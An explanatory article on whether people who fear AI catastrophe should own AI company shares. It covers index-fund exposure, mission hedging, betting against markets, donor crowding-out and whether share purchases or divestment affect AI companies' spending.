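# Should People Worried About AI Risk Invest in AI Companies?

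## What is being decided, and what is the financial case for AI shares?

Some people who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, own shares in the companies building it, while others with the same fears refuse to. Their dispute is partly about ethics and partly about finance. They argue mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main discussion sites of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

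Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in a listed company, such as Microsoft, Google or the chip designer Nvidia. A private company sells its shares by arrangement, mostly to large investors and its own staff. When a company issues new shares, investors buy them in the primary market and the company receives the money. In the secondary market, investors buy existing shares from each other, and the company receives nothing.

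Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was private until November 2026. It then raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Investors who bought in the offering funded Anthropic, but those who bought the next day paid the shareholders who sold to them.

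Most savers already own AI shares through index funds, which hold a whole market, usually in proportion to each company's value. In a 2026 post, the pseudonymous writer AshL put AI companies at about 30% of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. In a later and broader count, *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) found in October that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the index: 29 that work directly in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. On that count, someone with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund has almost $4,900 in AI-related companies.

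So index-fund holders already invest in AI companies. Their practical choice is whether to hold less AI stock than the market does, the same proportion, or more. Holding more is called overweighting, and selling all AI shares on ethical grounds is called divestment.

### Three reasons to overweight

An investor may think that the market underrates AI. A share price already reflects what investors as a group expect a company to earn, so the investor has to believe that AI companies will earn more for shareholders than their share prices imply, not just that AI will be enormous.

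Another reason to own AI shares is mission hedging, which means holding assets expected to rise when the problem one wants to solve gets worse, so that money arrives when it can do more good. AI shares can also insure one's own income. If AI takes over much of the work that people now do for pay, a programmer's salary may fall while AI companies' profits climb, and shares in those companies would replace some of the lost wages. An employee of an AI company who already receives much of her pay in its shares has far less need of this insurance.

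Hedging and insurance can justify buying AI shares at a fair price, because the buyer gets an ordinary return at a useful time. The claim that the shares are underpriced is more demanding, because it requires the investor to know something that the market price does not reflect.

### The 2023 portfolio and what became of it

The best-known attempt to turn that claim into a portfolio is *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a LessWrong dialogue from November 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned three people with financial backgrounds: Will Eden, a biotech investor; Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former trader; and Noah Kreutter, who had worked in quantitative finance for about four years.

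They agreed that AGI would make the economy grow very fast, which favours shares. It would also create so many profitable uses for capital that interest rates would rise, hurting holders of long-term bonds and helping people with fixed-rate mortgages. They disagreed about how to bet on this. Eden preferred broad index funds, because nobody can tell in advance which part of the supply chain will keep the profits, and an index automatically shifts towards the winners. Habryka found this too conservative. He thought his beliefs about AI differed a good deal from the market's, and he wanted to bet 20% to 40% of his portfolio on that difference.

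Kreutter's starting list was TSMC (the Taiwanese chip manufacturer), Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML (which makes chip-making machines) and Nvidia. Mowshowitz would not invest in TSMC because of the geopolitical risk. Habryka's final plan put about 50% in broad index funds, 20% in a technology or AI fund, 3–5% in each of the six companies, and 2–5% in long-dated call options, which give the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. The other three thought this reasonable. The participants also briefly discussed whether such investments help the companies or impair the investor's judgment.

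About a year later, a commenter calculated that Kreutter's six shares, weighted by company size, had returned about 60% a year, far ahead of the S&P 500. IRBO, a fund Eden had mentioned when Habryka asked for an AI index, returned only 12% in 2024. Investors who relied on a fund with AI in its description would have missed most of the gain. IRBO's largest holdings at the time of the dialogue included Splunk, then a takeover target, and MicroStrategy, which behaves like a leveraged bet on cryptocurrency.

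Another commenter replied that the 60% should not be set beside the index's raw return, because the six shares were riskier. The usual correction is the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (return − return on safe cash) ÷ volatility

Volatility here is the standard deviation of annual returns. The six shares had a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, which the commenter called pretty good because it matched the threshold for trades at the hedge fund where they had worked. With cash at 5%, a 60% return and a ratio of 2.0 imply volatility of about 27%. If the index returned 25% with volatility of 12%, an investor who borrowed enough to raise that volatility to 27% would have made about 51%. On those illustrative figures, most of the shares' apparent advantage over the index came from taking more risk. A Sharpe ratio measured over a single year also has a standard error of about 1, so 2.0 is encouraging evidence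 of good selection but well short of proof.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has since made a bolder version of the same bet. He wrote a long essay in 2024 predicting AGI within a few years and then founded a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to invest on that view. The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026, as Li Dan (李丹) reported in *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*. AI shares plunged in July, and the fund had to sell about $16 billion of listed shares to Citadel, a larger rival, in under 24 hours. It lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

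The fund was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to the investor letter reported in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026). An investment of $100 at the start of the year grew to $539 by the end of June, and the 65% loss then reduced it to $189. But an investor who joined on 1 July had only $35 left of each $100 by the end of September.

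Much of the damage came from leverage, which means investing with borrowed money or derivatives. The fund had borrowed about $3 or more for each dollar of its own, according to Zhao Ying (赵颖), in *“AI股神”崩盘记*, and had concentrated heavily on two memory-chip makers, SanDisk and Micron. With $4 of shares for each $1 of capital, a 25% fall wipes out the capital, and lenders demand their money well before that point. The fund therefore had to sell as prices fell, whereas an investor without debt could have kept their shares. Eden had warned of this risk in 2023, describing a sudden crash that leaves borrowers with their holdings sold off and in debt to their brokers. By autumn the fund had rebuilt a substantial AI portfolio, just before another sell-off, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

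### How far AI shares can outrun the index

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the most ambitious numerical case for overweighting AI shares in a 2024 discussion on the EA Forum. He argued that if transformative AI starts to arrive, AI companies might go from 5% of the index to 50% or more. They would beat the index about tenfold, and everything else would lag it by a factor of two. An index-fund holder would end up with 10% as much as someone who held only AI shares, and someone who had divested completely would end up with 5% as much.

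The arithmetic is right, given the inputs. Suppose a group of companies makes up a fraction s of the index at the start and f at the end, while the index grows by a factor of G. If no company issues new stock, the group's value grows by a factor of G × f/s. Its advantage over the index is therefore f/s, regardless of how much the index grows. Since f cannot exceed 100%, the advantage cannot exceed 1/s.

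| Estimate | Starting share | Advantage if the group reaches 50% | Maximum advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 2024 | 5% | 10× | 20× |
| AshL, 2026 | about 30% | 1.7× | 3.3× |
| Bianco, October 2026 | 48.68% | 1.03× | 2.05× |

Much of the gap between 5% and 30% comes from different definitions of an AI company. In the same 2024 discussion, another participant noted that Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and Broadcom already made up around 30% of the S&P 500. Todd's 5% must leave most of these out. It is consistent with counting only companies whose business is mainly AI, since Nvidia alone made up roughly 5% of the index in the first half of 2024. The 30% figure counts the full value of each company, including non-AI businesses such as Amazon's warehouses.

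Either definition is defensible, but the tenfold calculation has to use the same one for AI's starting and future shares of the index. If the AI half of the future index includes Google and Microsoft, they belong in the starting share too, and most of the tenfold gain disappears. New listings can also raise AI's share without any gain to people who already held AI shares, as would happen if index funds added a $1.5 trillion Anthropic. A single company, or a narrow group of them, could still do far better than the returns in the table, but the investor would have to pick it.

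For someone starting from today's index, the stakes of a moderate tilt toward AI are fairly modest. An investor who holds 70% in Bianco's 41 companies and 30% in the rest ends up about 27% ahead of an index-fund holder if AI grows to 80% of the index, and about 16% behind if it shrinks to 30%. The tilt is a reasonable bet for someone who has better information than the market, but skipping it means forgoing far less than 90% of future wealth.

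Todd worried about crashes, though about half of his share exposure was in AI companies. Nvidia's shares had fallen by more than 50% in 2018 and by 60% in 2022. Option prices implied annual volatility of about 60%, from which he estimated about a 15% chance that they would halve again within a year. Some commenters objected that the chance was only 5%, based on the option's delta, which is the change in its price for each dollar's move in the share. Todd's estimate looks closer, because delta badly understates the chance of a large fall when volatility is this high. With 60% volatility and 5% interest, the standard Black–Scholes formula gives a delta of about 6% and a probability of about 17%.

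He also thought a crash could come while the technology was still improving. Spending on AI chips was based on the expectation that AI software would soon earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and failing to double revenue in a single year might disappoint investors. Other assets would probably fall at the same time, so people funding AI safety work could lose half their capital.

### Should people who expect doom bet against the market?

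By contrast, Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, argues that people who really expect AI to end in disaster should short the market, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Few of them do, which he takes as a sign that they do not quite believe what they say.

One reply is that shares may soar before any catastrophe. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be very profitable first, and a short seller could be ruined during the boom. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) answered Cowen that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well. Another reply is that people killed in a catastrophe could not spend their winnings. The LessWrong post *You can't really bet on doom* adds that timing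 is a problem, because someone who bets on collapse in 2028–2030 may lose the money in an economic boom and then see the collapse arrive in 2032.

Cowen has since refined the proposal. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he recommends staying invested and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. An out-of-the-money put is the right to sell at a fixed price well below today's, so it pays only after a large fall. The buyer can lose no more than the premium, so the puts can't ruin them in a boom. Cowen answers the objection that the winnings would be worthless by arguing that many bad scenarios include a stage when catastrophe is visible but markets are still open, so the holder could cash in.

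The disagreement is now about that last claim, and a high probability of doom does not settle it. Puts pay off if a severe crash comes before they expire and money still matters afterwards. If $5,000 of puts would pay $100,000 in such a crash, the buyer breaks even when its probability is 5% a year. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% but expects it to come suddenly after a boom has no reason to buy puts, while someone who expects a series of worsening accidents may have a good reason. However, waiting for a crash is expensive. VIXM, a fund that tracks expected market volatility, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years.

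A formal model gives a similar answer. "The end times portfolio is long", a November 2024 post on the blog Model Thinking that Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) excerpts at length, divides savings among a safe bond, an AI share and a non-AI share. In the standard solution to such problems, the fraction of wealth to hold in the AI share is

w₁ = [σ₂²(μ₁ − r) − σ₁₂(μ₂ − r)] ÷ [η(σ₁²σ₂² − σ₁₂²)]

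where r is the bond's return, μ₁ and μ₂ are the expected returns on the AI and non-AI shares, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, σ₁₂ is their covariance (how far they move together) and η is the investor's aversion to risk. The probability of doom does not appear. It makes the future count for less, which can be a reason to spend more now, but it does not change how to divide what remains. Shorting AI makes sense only if its expected return is low enough to make the top line negative.

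The model assumes that returns behave the same way every year until the end, so it excludes the slow, visible disaster that Cowen has in mind. Under that assumption, an investor should always hold some non-AI shares if they tend to move in the opposite direction from AI shares and both are expected to beat bonds. Bianco found that the correlation between the two had turned slightly negative over the past year, which gives even a confident AI investor a reason to keep a substantial holding in the non-AI half of the index.

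## Is money worth more when AI moves faster than expected?

Mission hedging with AI shares makes sense only if a dollar does more good in futures where those shares rise. The argument began with charitable endowments investing in oil companies.

### From oil shares to AI shares

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, Brigitte Roth Tran (2015) asked how a charity's endowment should treat a company whose business works against the charity's mission. Most endowments either ignore the conflict or divest. Roth Tran argued that a foundation fighting climate change might do better to buy extra oil shares, because they would pay the most in the years when the foundation had the most work to do. Ordinary investors diversify to avoid the risks specific to one company or industry, but in the published version, Roth Tran (2019) argued that such a foundation may want those risks because they can rise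 and fall with the problem it works on.

"This is a specific strategy for specific foundations," she told the American Economic Association (2019). According to the association's article, the strategy doesn't suit universities, because their missions have little to do with climate change and oil shares would not act as a hedge for them.

Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes in a 2018 post on the EA Forum. A donor worried about AI would buy shares in the technology companies that might speed it up, then give the profits to safety work. His worked example, however, was about climate. In it, a foundation with $1 million chooses between a diversified portfolio and a fossil-fuel hedge, and mild and severe warming are equally likely. He measured the good done in QALYs, or years of healthy life.

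| | Mild warming | Severe warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from the hedge | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| Profit from the diversified portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| QALYs per $1,000 donated | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| QALYs with the hedge | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |
| QALYs with the diversified portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

The hedge earns $15,000 less on average and still does more good. If W is the money available and m is the good done per dollar, then

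E[Wm] = E[W]E[m] + Cov(W, m)

where E means the average and Cov the covariance. In thousands of dollars, the hedge's first term is 35 × 55 = 1,925. Its covariance is 25 × 45 = 1,125, since profit and effectiveness are both above average by those amounts in one case and below by the same amounts in the other. The total is 3,050. The diversified portfolio pays the same either way, so its covariance is zero and its total is 50 × 55 = 2,750.

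The result depends heavily on donations being ten times as effective in the severe case as in the mild one. If a $1,000 donation produces 10 QALYs in the mild case, the hedge does better only if the same donation produces more than 40 in the severe case. The table also counts only profits. If the foundation spent its $1 million as well, both strategies would gain another 55,000 QALYs, and the hedge's advantage would shrink from 11% to about 0.5%.

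### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, tried to put numbers on the AI case in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022). Dickens asked which of three assets donors should put their next dollar into: a "legacy" holding that they already own and want to sell, such as a founder's shares; the diversified portfolio with the best return for its risk; or a hedge, such as a basket of AI shares. Donors as a group start with half their money in the legacy holding, half in the diversified portfolio and none in the hedge.

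The model needs a formula for how much good money does. Leaving out constants, it is

U = −b × W^(1−γ) ÷ (γ − 1)

where b is AI progress, W is the donors' wealth and γ, which is greater than 1, is their aversion to risk. With γ = 2 this is simply −b/W. AI progress makes things worse and money repairs the damage, but no amount of money can repair more than all of it. An extra dollar is worth b × W^(−γ), so doubling AI progress doubles the value of a dollar. Dickens admits to having "basically made up" the function.

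In this model, the choice between assets depends only on how AI progress might differ from its expected speed. Someone certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2029 has nothing to hedge, even though their timelines are short.

So Dickens needed to know how much AI progress varies around its expected path, and used three proxies that gave very different estimates. The revenue of US industries had a volatility of 17.6%, or 19.9% after subtracting the market's growth. Scores on machine-learning benchmarks gave 15.4%. Forecasts of when AGI would arrive on the prediction site Metaculus gave 8.9% across forecasters and 4.3% when Dickens followed the group's forecast over time.

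Dickens also needed to know how closely share prices track AI progress. Across US industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's share returns and its revenue was 0.21, or 0.04 after removing the overall market's movements. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with benchmark progress, barely higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. Dickens assumed a correlation of 0.2 for a simple hedge, guessed that a carefully built one might reach 0.4, and treated 0.5 as the ceiling.

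A rough version of the model makes the trade-off easier to see. The value of moving a dollar into an asset is approximately

expected return − γ × Cov(asset, current portfolio) + Cov(asset, AI progress)

The last term is the benefit of hedging. Dickens compared assets at the same volatility, 30% a year, using borrowed money to reach it. With a correlation of 0.2 and AI volatility of 15%, the hedging benefit is 0.2 × 30% × 15%, or 0.9 percentage points a year. On his assumptions, the diversified portfolio returns 12% a year at 30% volatility and the AI basket about 8%. The donors already hold a lot of the diversified portfolio, so buying more of it adds more risk. Adjusting for this with γ = 2 narrows the gap from 4 points to 1.3, which is still more than the hedging benefit.

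| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation needed, Dickens | Rough version, γ = 2 | Rough version, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Dickens found no plausible correlation that would justify the hedge at volatilities below 10%. The two right-hand columns matter because the post gives risk aversion as 1.5 in its inputs but 2 in its appendix. The published thresholds fit 2, which Dickens describes as favorable to hedging. At 1.5, even a hedge with a correlation of 0.4 would be worthwhile only if the volatility of AI progress were near the top of its estimated range.

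These thresholds also assume that the alternative is a plain mix of global shares and bonds. Dickens preferred a portfolio tilted towards cheap shares and recent winners, with a trend-following fund added. Hedging did worse than that portfolio even under optimistic assumptions. He was 70% confident that AI safety donors should not mission hedge with their next dollar, and 60% confident that they should not overweight AI shares at all. He was less sure of the second because AI shares might beat the market. Compared with the plain mix, one extra percentage point of return a year was enough to justify overweighting them, even when they were a poor hedge.

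### How well the 2022 numbers have lasted

The case for the diversified portfolio depends on cheap borrowing, and this is its most outdated part. Dickens assumed that loans cost 2% a year, when one large broker was charging 1.83%. By 2025, LessWrong users comparing leveraged portfolios were assuming 5.5%. The global mix has a volatility of 9%, so reaching 30% takes about $3.30 of assets for each $1 of capital. If those assets return 5%, the investor earns about 12% with loans at 2%, but only about 3.8% with loans at 5.5%, which is less than with no loan at all. Higher interest rates also raise the expected return on bonds, so the comparison needs new inputs and might still favour the diversified portfolio.

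The strategy was always risky, too. Dickens estimates that a well-diversified portfolio run at 30% volatility would have lost about 70% in the 2008 recession and 85% in the Great Depression. He thought that investors who cannot borrow should probably put their next dollar into the hedge, because without leverage the diversified portfolio's return is not much higher. But when he looks for the best overall portfolio in his appendix, it includes none of the hedge if borrowing is limited to $1 for each $1 of capital. His model therefore doesn't settle whether an ordinary saver with a brokerage account should buy the hedge.

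The correlations were weak evidence even in 2022. The semiconductor comparison covered 2008 to 2021, or about 14 annual observations. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.64, so the hedge could be useless or better than Dickens thought possible.

AI companies' shares probably follow AI progress more closely than they did in 2022. Back then, AI was a small part of Google's business, and Dickens could find only about a dozen AI funds, nearly all less than four years old. Investors now value much of the stock market on its AI prospects. But prices still move for other reasons, as in July 2026, when semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Annual data since 2022 cannot show whether the link has strengthened, because a correlation of 0.5 measured over five years would be compatible with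 a true value anywhere between −0.68 and 0.96.

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) examines when to give but does not update Dickens's earlier hedging estimates. It assumes that money stops mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms the world beyond recognition. With a median singularity date seven years away, a donor in the model gives about 20% of the starting sum in the first year and less each year after. The model leaves out investment returns. When a commenter suggested that AI funds might return 50–100% a year, as some recently had, Dickens replied that such high returns are, if anything, a reason to expect lower ones next.

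### Which way does the need move?

Kit Harris, commenting on Hillebrandt's post, suspected that most of the challenge was finding an asset whose price reliably rises or reliably falls when donations become more effective, and thought that most discussions skipped this step. An investor who knows the price will rise should buy, and one who knows it will fall should sell. Often the direction is unclear, and then there is little to gain from doing either.

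Faster AI progress can hurt AI shareholders if it comes from a competitor or makes a company's product cheap to copy. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply. A donor's need for money may also depend on which company is ahead. A donor who considers Anthropic the most responsible developer will want money most if a less careful rival takes the lead, and Anthropic's shares would be the wrong ones to own in that case.

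Money could instead be worth more when AI moves slower than expected. Suppose that preventing a catastrophe takes a certain amount of safety research before transformative AI arrives. If AI comes very fast, the research may fall far short whatever one donor gives, and her money achieves nothing. If AI comes slowly, the field may get close enough for her donation to make the difference. A donor who believes this should hold less AI stock than the market does, so that she has more to give in slow-AI worlds, the only ones where she can succeed. Dickens calls this strategy mission leveraging, and notes that his own simple pass-or-fail version of the problem might imply it.

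He nevertheless accepted hedging's premise that money is worth more when AI moves faster than expected, and used an analogy to explain why. Researchers draw ideas from an urn, and any draw might produce the one that solves the problem. Funding one more draw is more likely to be decisive if only a few years remain, because with decades left somebody else would probably draw the same idea later. The analogy holds only if there is enough time to test the idea and persuade AI companies to adopt it. The value of money therefore probably rises at first as AI speeds up and then falls, and the donor has to guess where it peaks.

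A donor who is wrong about when donations are worth more can do much less good by hedging than by diversifying. If donations in Hillebrandt's example were worth 100 QALYs per $1,000 when the hedge did badly and 10 when it did well, the covariance would be −1,125 and the hedge would produce 800 QALYs instead of 3,050. The diversified portfolio produces 2,750, so a donor would have to be about 87% sure that donations are worth more when the hedge does well before buying it. The threshold is this high mainly because the hedge gives up $15,000 of profit. If the hedge cost nothing on average, the donor would only need to be more than 50% sure.

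A spreadsheet on the EA Forum shows how widely estimates of the value of AI investments as a hedge can vary. It assumed that if timelines are short, AI companies return 20% a year for ten years and money is ten times as useful. Under those assumptions, the hedge was worth an extra 2 percentage points of return a year. Another user pointed out that volatile investments compound more slowly, and cut the AI portfolio's average growth from 4.7% to 1.3%, which turned the benefit into a loss of 1.1 points. But if money were 100 times as useful in the short-timelines world, the hedge would be worth an extra 24% even with the lower growth rate. Donors can't use market data to determine whether ten or 100 is the better estimate.

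### Will the money arrive in time?

Even if money is worth more when AI moves faster, a donor needs time to sell the shares and give the money away, and the recipients need time to hire people and do the work. Dickens tried a second formula in which wealth compounds until transformative AI arrives and then stops mattering, so fast progress leaves fewer years for the hedge to grow. He found no reasonable inputs that favoured hedging, and thought this formula might be the more accurate of the two. A hedger also needs AI to raise profits well before it becomes dangerous, and Dickens thought a fast takeoff, which would give little warning, was 70% likely.

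Private shares lengthen the delay because they are harder to sell. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, defends investing in AI companies partly because his philanthropy is needed more when AI progresses faster. But he concedes that illiquidity is "a big constraint" and that the policy does not work too well in very short timelines. Anthropic has since listed its shares publicly, though insiders often have to wait about six months after a listing before they can sell. Shareholders in AI companies that are still private depend on occasional sales that the company arranges. Someone hedging against AI arriving within two years should therefore prefer shares she can sell immediately.

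Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, rejects the deadline. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a conversation with his colleague Tom Davidson, he argued that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. By then, their investments might have grown 10 to 100 times, and they could hire thousands of AI researchers instead of waiting years for charities to recruit. If he is right, the gains from AI shares would arrive when they are most useful. But he worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from one real project after another, a process that even very capable AI could not speed up.

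Carol N (2026) replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that people may already have lost their influence by then, and that organisations need years to earn trust and work out what to do. MacAskill's draft had a large donor spending perhaps 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and she thought it should be 30–50%. A commenter quoted Mowshowitz, who said more bluntly that by the time the money arrives, humanity will either have lost or be winning and have plenty of funding.

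Carol N traced part of this dispute to ethics. MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so he believes money could still achieve a lot after the danger of extinction has passed. A donor who only wants to prevent extinction has much less reason to wait before giving, and so less use for a hedge that pays out late.

### When other safety donors own the same shares

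Many AI safety funders, including Anthropic's staff and early investors, own AI shares. If AI booms, they will have much more to give, so an extra donated dollar may do little good.

Jeff Kaufman, a long-time effective altruist donor, worked through the arithmetic in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). In his example, other people give his favourite charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. If he has already given $100,000, another $100,000 raises this year's funding by 9%, but would raise next year's by only 1%. He concluded that he should probably give more right away. The valuation then under discussion for Anthropic was $300 billion, a fifth of its valuation when it listed eleven months later.

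Carol N offered a larger version. A donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's funding. If she waits for her money to grow tenfold, she will have $10 billion, or about 1% of the $1 trillion a year that other donors will be giving. This is a good argument for giving early, but it is less relevant to what she should hold while waiting. Her money and theirs grow by the same factor of ten, so her share falls because they have started giving, not because she owns AI stock. If she had held cash instead, her $1 billion would be 0.1% of the total.

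The argument against AI shares is that an extra dollar may do more good if they crash, because other donors who hold them will have less to give. Suppose those donors' holdings are equally likely to end up worth $180 million in a boom or $20 million in a crash, and that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to the need divided by total funding. If the need is the same in both cases, a dollar does nine times as much good after the crash. A donor who accepts these assumptions should hold something that keeps its value in a crash. AI shares are the better hedge only if the need is more than nine times as great in the boom.

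Dickens's model can account for this, but in 2022 he assumed that almost nobody was hedging AI. If the legacy half of the donors' combined portfolio consists of AI shares, buying more of them adds as much risk as buying the diversified portfolio, and the full 4-point gap in return remains. In the rough version above, with AI volatility of 15%, the correlation needed rises from 0.29 to 0.89. At 10% volatility, no correlation is high enough. These figures use his 2022 returns and borrowing costs, so the size of the increase is more informative than the exact threshold.

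Crowding out is weaker for a donor with unusual priorities. Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic's employees might want to fund different things from him, and a donor who funds work those employees ignore can disregard their wealth. The effect on political spending is harder to judge, because companies and investors who oppose AI regulation also grow richer in a boom. Safety advocates may then need more money just to keep up, while each dollar buys less influence.

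## Does buying shares speed up AI development?

Someone who buys $1,000 of Nvidia shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, not Nvidia. The purchase speeds up AI only if it causes a lasting rise in the share price and Nvidia responds by spending more on AI. Pass-through is the extra AI spending caused by each dollar of share purchases. If $1,000 of purchases leads to $20 of extra AI spending, the pass-through is 2%.

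### What a company can do with a higher share price

A company selling new shares gets more money for each one when the price is high. But some large technology companies, such as Microsoft in 2023, buy back more shares than they issue, and a higher price makes those buybacks more expensive.

A company can also use its shares to buy other companies or pay its staff. One participant in *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* noted that many large technology companies issue several percent of their shares to employees each year. If a company grants $10 billion of shares a year and its share price falls by 1%, it must issue about 1% more shares to provide the same pay, which costs existing shareholders about $100 million. The company still has the same amount of cash, so its AI spending falls only if managers respond by hiring fewer people.

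Borrowing can become cheaper too. Lenders see a high market value as a cushion, because the company could sell shares to repay them.

A higher share price means that investors are accepting a lower return. This reduces the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer to raise money. A data centre expected to earn 8.05% a year is worth building if investors require 8%, but not if they require 8.1%.

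### Do other investors undo the effect?

A common argument against divestment is that someone else will buy the shares. Microsoft's expected profits are the same whoever owns it, so if ethical investors push the price down by selling, other investors will buy the underpriced shares until the price recovers.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, challenged this argument in *Analyzing divestment* (Christiano, 2019) and explained his reasoning in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). Investors want to spread their money across industries. If ethical investors sell their oil shares, others have to hold more oil shares than they would like, and they will take on the extra risk only for a higher expected return. The share price therefore stays a little lower than before.

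Christiano's other point was that a small amount of divestment is almost free. A standard model of investors who weigh return against risk shows why:

rise in the companies' cost of capital = γσ²(1 − ρ²) × s × θ ÷ (1 − θ)

yearly cost to one seller = ½γσ²(1 − ρ²) × x²

Here, s is the companies' share of the market, θ is the fraction of all investors' wealth that avoids them, and x is the fraction of the seller's portfolio that she gives up. As before, γ is risk aversion and σ is volatility. The correlation between these companies' shares and the rest of the market is ρ.

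The seller's cost grows with the square of the amount she sells. With γ = 2, volatility of 18% and no correlation, an investor with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund loses the equivalent of 32 cents a year by selling $1,000 of AI shares. Selling all her AI shares, worth $48,680 by Bianco's count, costs her the equivalent of about $770 a year.

The term σ²(1 − ρ²), which appears in both formulas, measures how poorly other shares substitute for the ones she sells. If they are good substitutes, other investors undo most of her effect, but she also gives up very little. Christiano concluded that the ratio of benefit to cost does not depend on how much of her effect other investors offset.

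All this assumes that the seller thinks AI shares are fairly priced and does not want them as a hedge. If she expects them to beat the market by 3 percentage points a year, even the first $1,000 she sells costs her $30 a year.

Christiano also proposed a fund that would short the worst companies in an industry and buy similar ones with better practices, so that most of the risk cancels out. He thought an investor might give up less than $1 to cut a harmful company's output by more than $5. A critic on the EA Forum found this implausible because, if it were true, companies could dominate a market by shorting their competitors. Christiano said the total effects are smaller than advocates of divestment often imply.

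*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates that divestment at its current scale raises the cost of capital by only 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. This estimate is based on ethical investors holding less than 2% of US stock-market wealth and avoiding about a quarter of companies, whose shares move very closely with the rest. The effect would become significant only if ethical investors held more than 80% of the market. A more generous count of ethical investors raises the estimate to 8 basis points, but Berk said in an interview that even this would be too small to affect companies' investment (Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*).

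The 0.44 basis point figure doesn't apply directly to AI, because AI-related companies make up almost half of the S&P 500 and their shares have recently moved independently of the rest. The formula above gives 0.44 with volatility of 18% and a correlation of 0.93. Setting s to 48.68% and the correlation to zero raises the result to 6.4 basis points, about 14 times as much. That is still below the level Berk dismisses. It also relies on a correlation measured over a single year, and would require investors holding 2% of all investors' wealth to avoid AI.

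Other research finds larger effects on prices. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the value of the whole stock market by about $5, and that the effect lasts a long time. Many funds must keep a set proportion of their money in shares, so their demand responds only weakly to prices. The paper estimates that a 5% rise in the market reduces investors' demand for shares by only about 1%. Buying shares in a single company has a smaller effect, because investors can switch to similar shares. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) estimates that each $1 of shares bought adds about $1 to the company's market value, even when the buyer has no special information.

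These findings differ widely. If the owners of 2% of a company sell their shares, the $1-for-$1 rule implies that the share price falls by about 2%. For a company that pays out 3% of its value each year, 0.44 basis points corresponds to a fall of only 0.15%.

A price effect may also fade. In *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, Davies and Van Wesep point out that investors who buy the cheaper shares earn higher returns, so they own a growing part of the economy and the discount shrinks. This takes time, so the objection is weaker for someone who expects transformative AI within a few years.

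Across thousands of projects, a change of a few basis points can change the decision on some that were barely worth doing, though Berk may be right that no manager would notice it. An investor therefore needs to estimate the average effect per dollar, which depends on how much a company's spending responds to its share price.

### Do rich companies need investors' money?

In the 2023 dialogue, Mowshowitz had ethical concerns about investing in private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where an investor could affect the cost of capital. He thought Microsoft and Google were different because they had "infinite war chests" and would spend the same on AI regardless. Nvidia was limited by how fast it could expand production. Another participant made an exception for billionaires, whose purchases might be large enough to matter.

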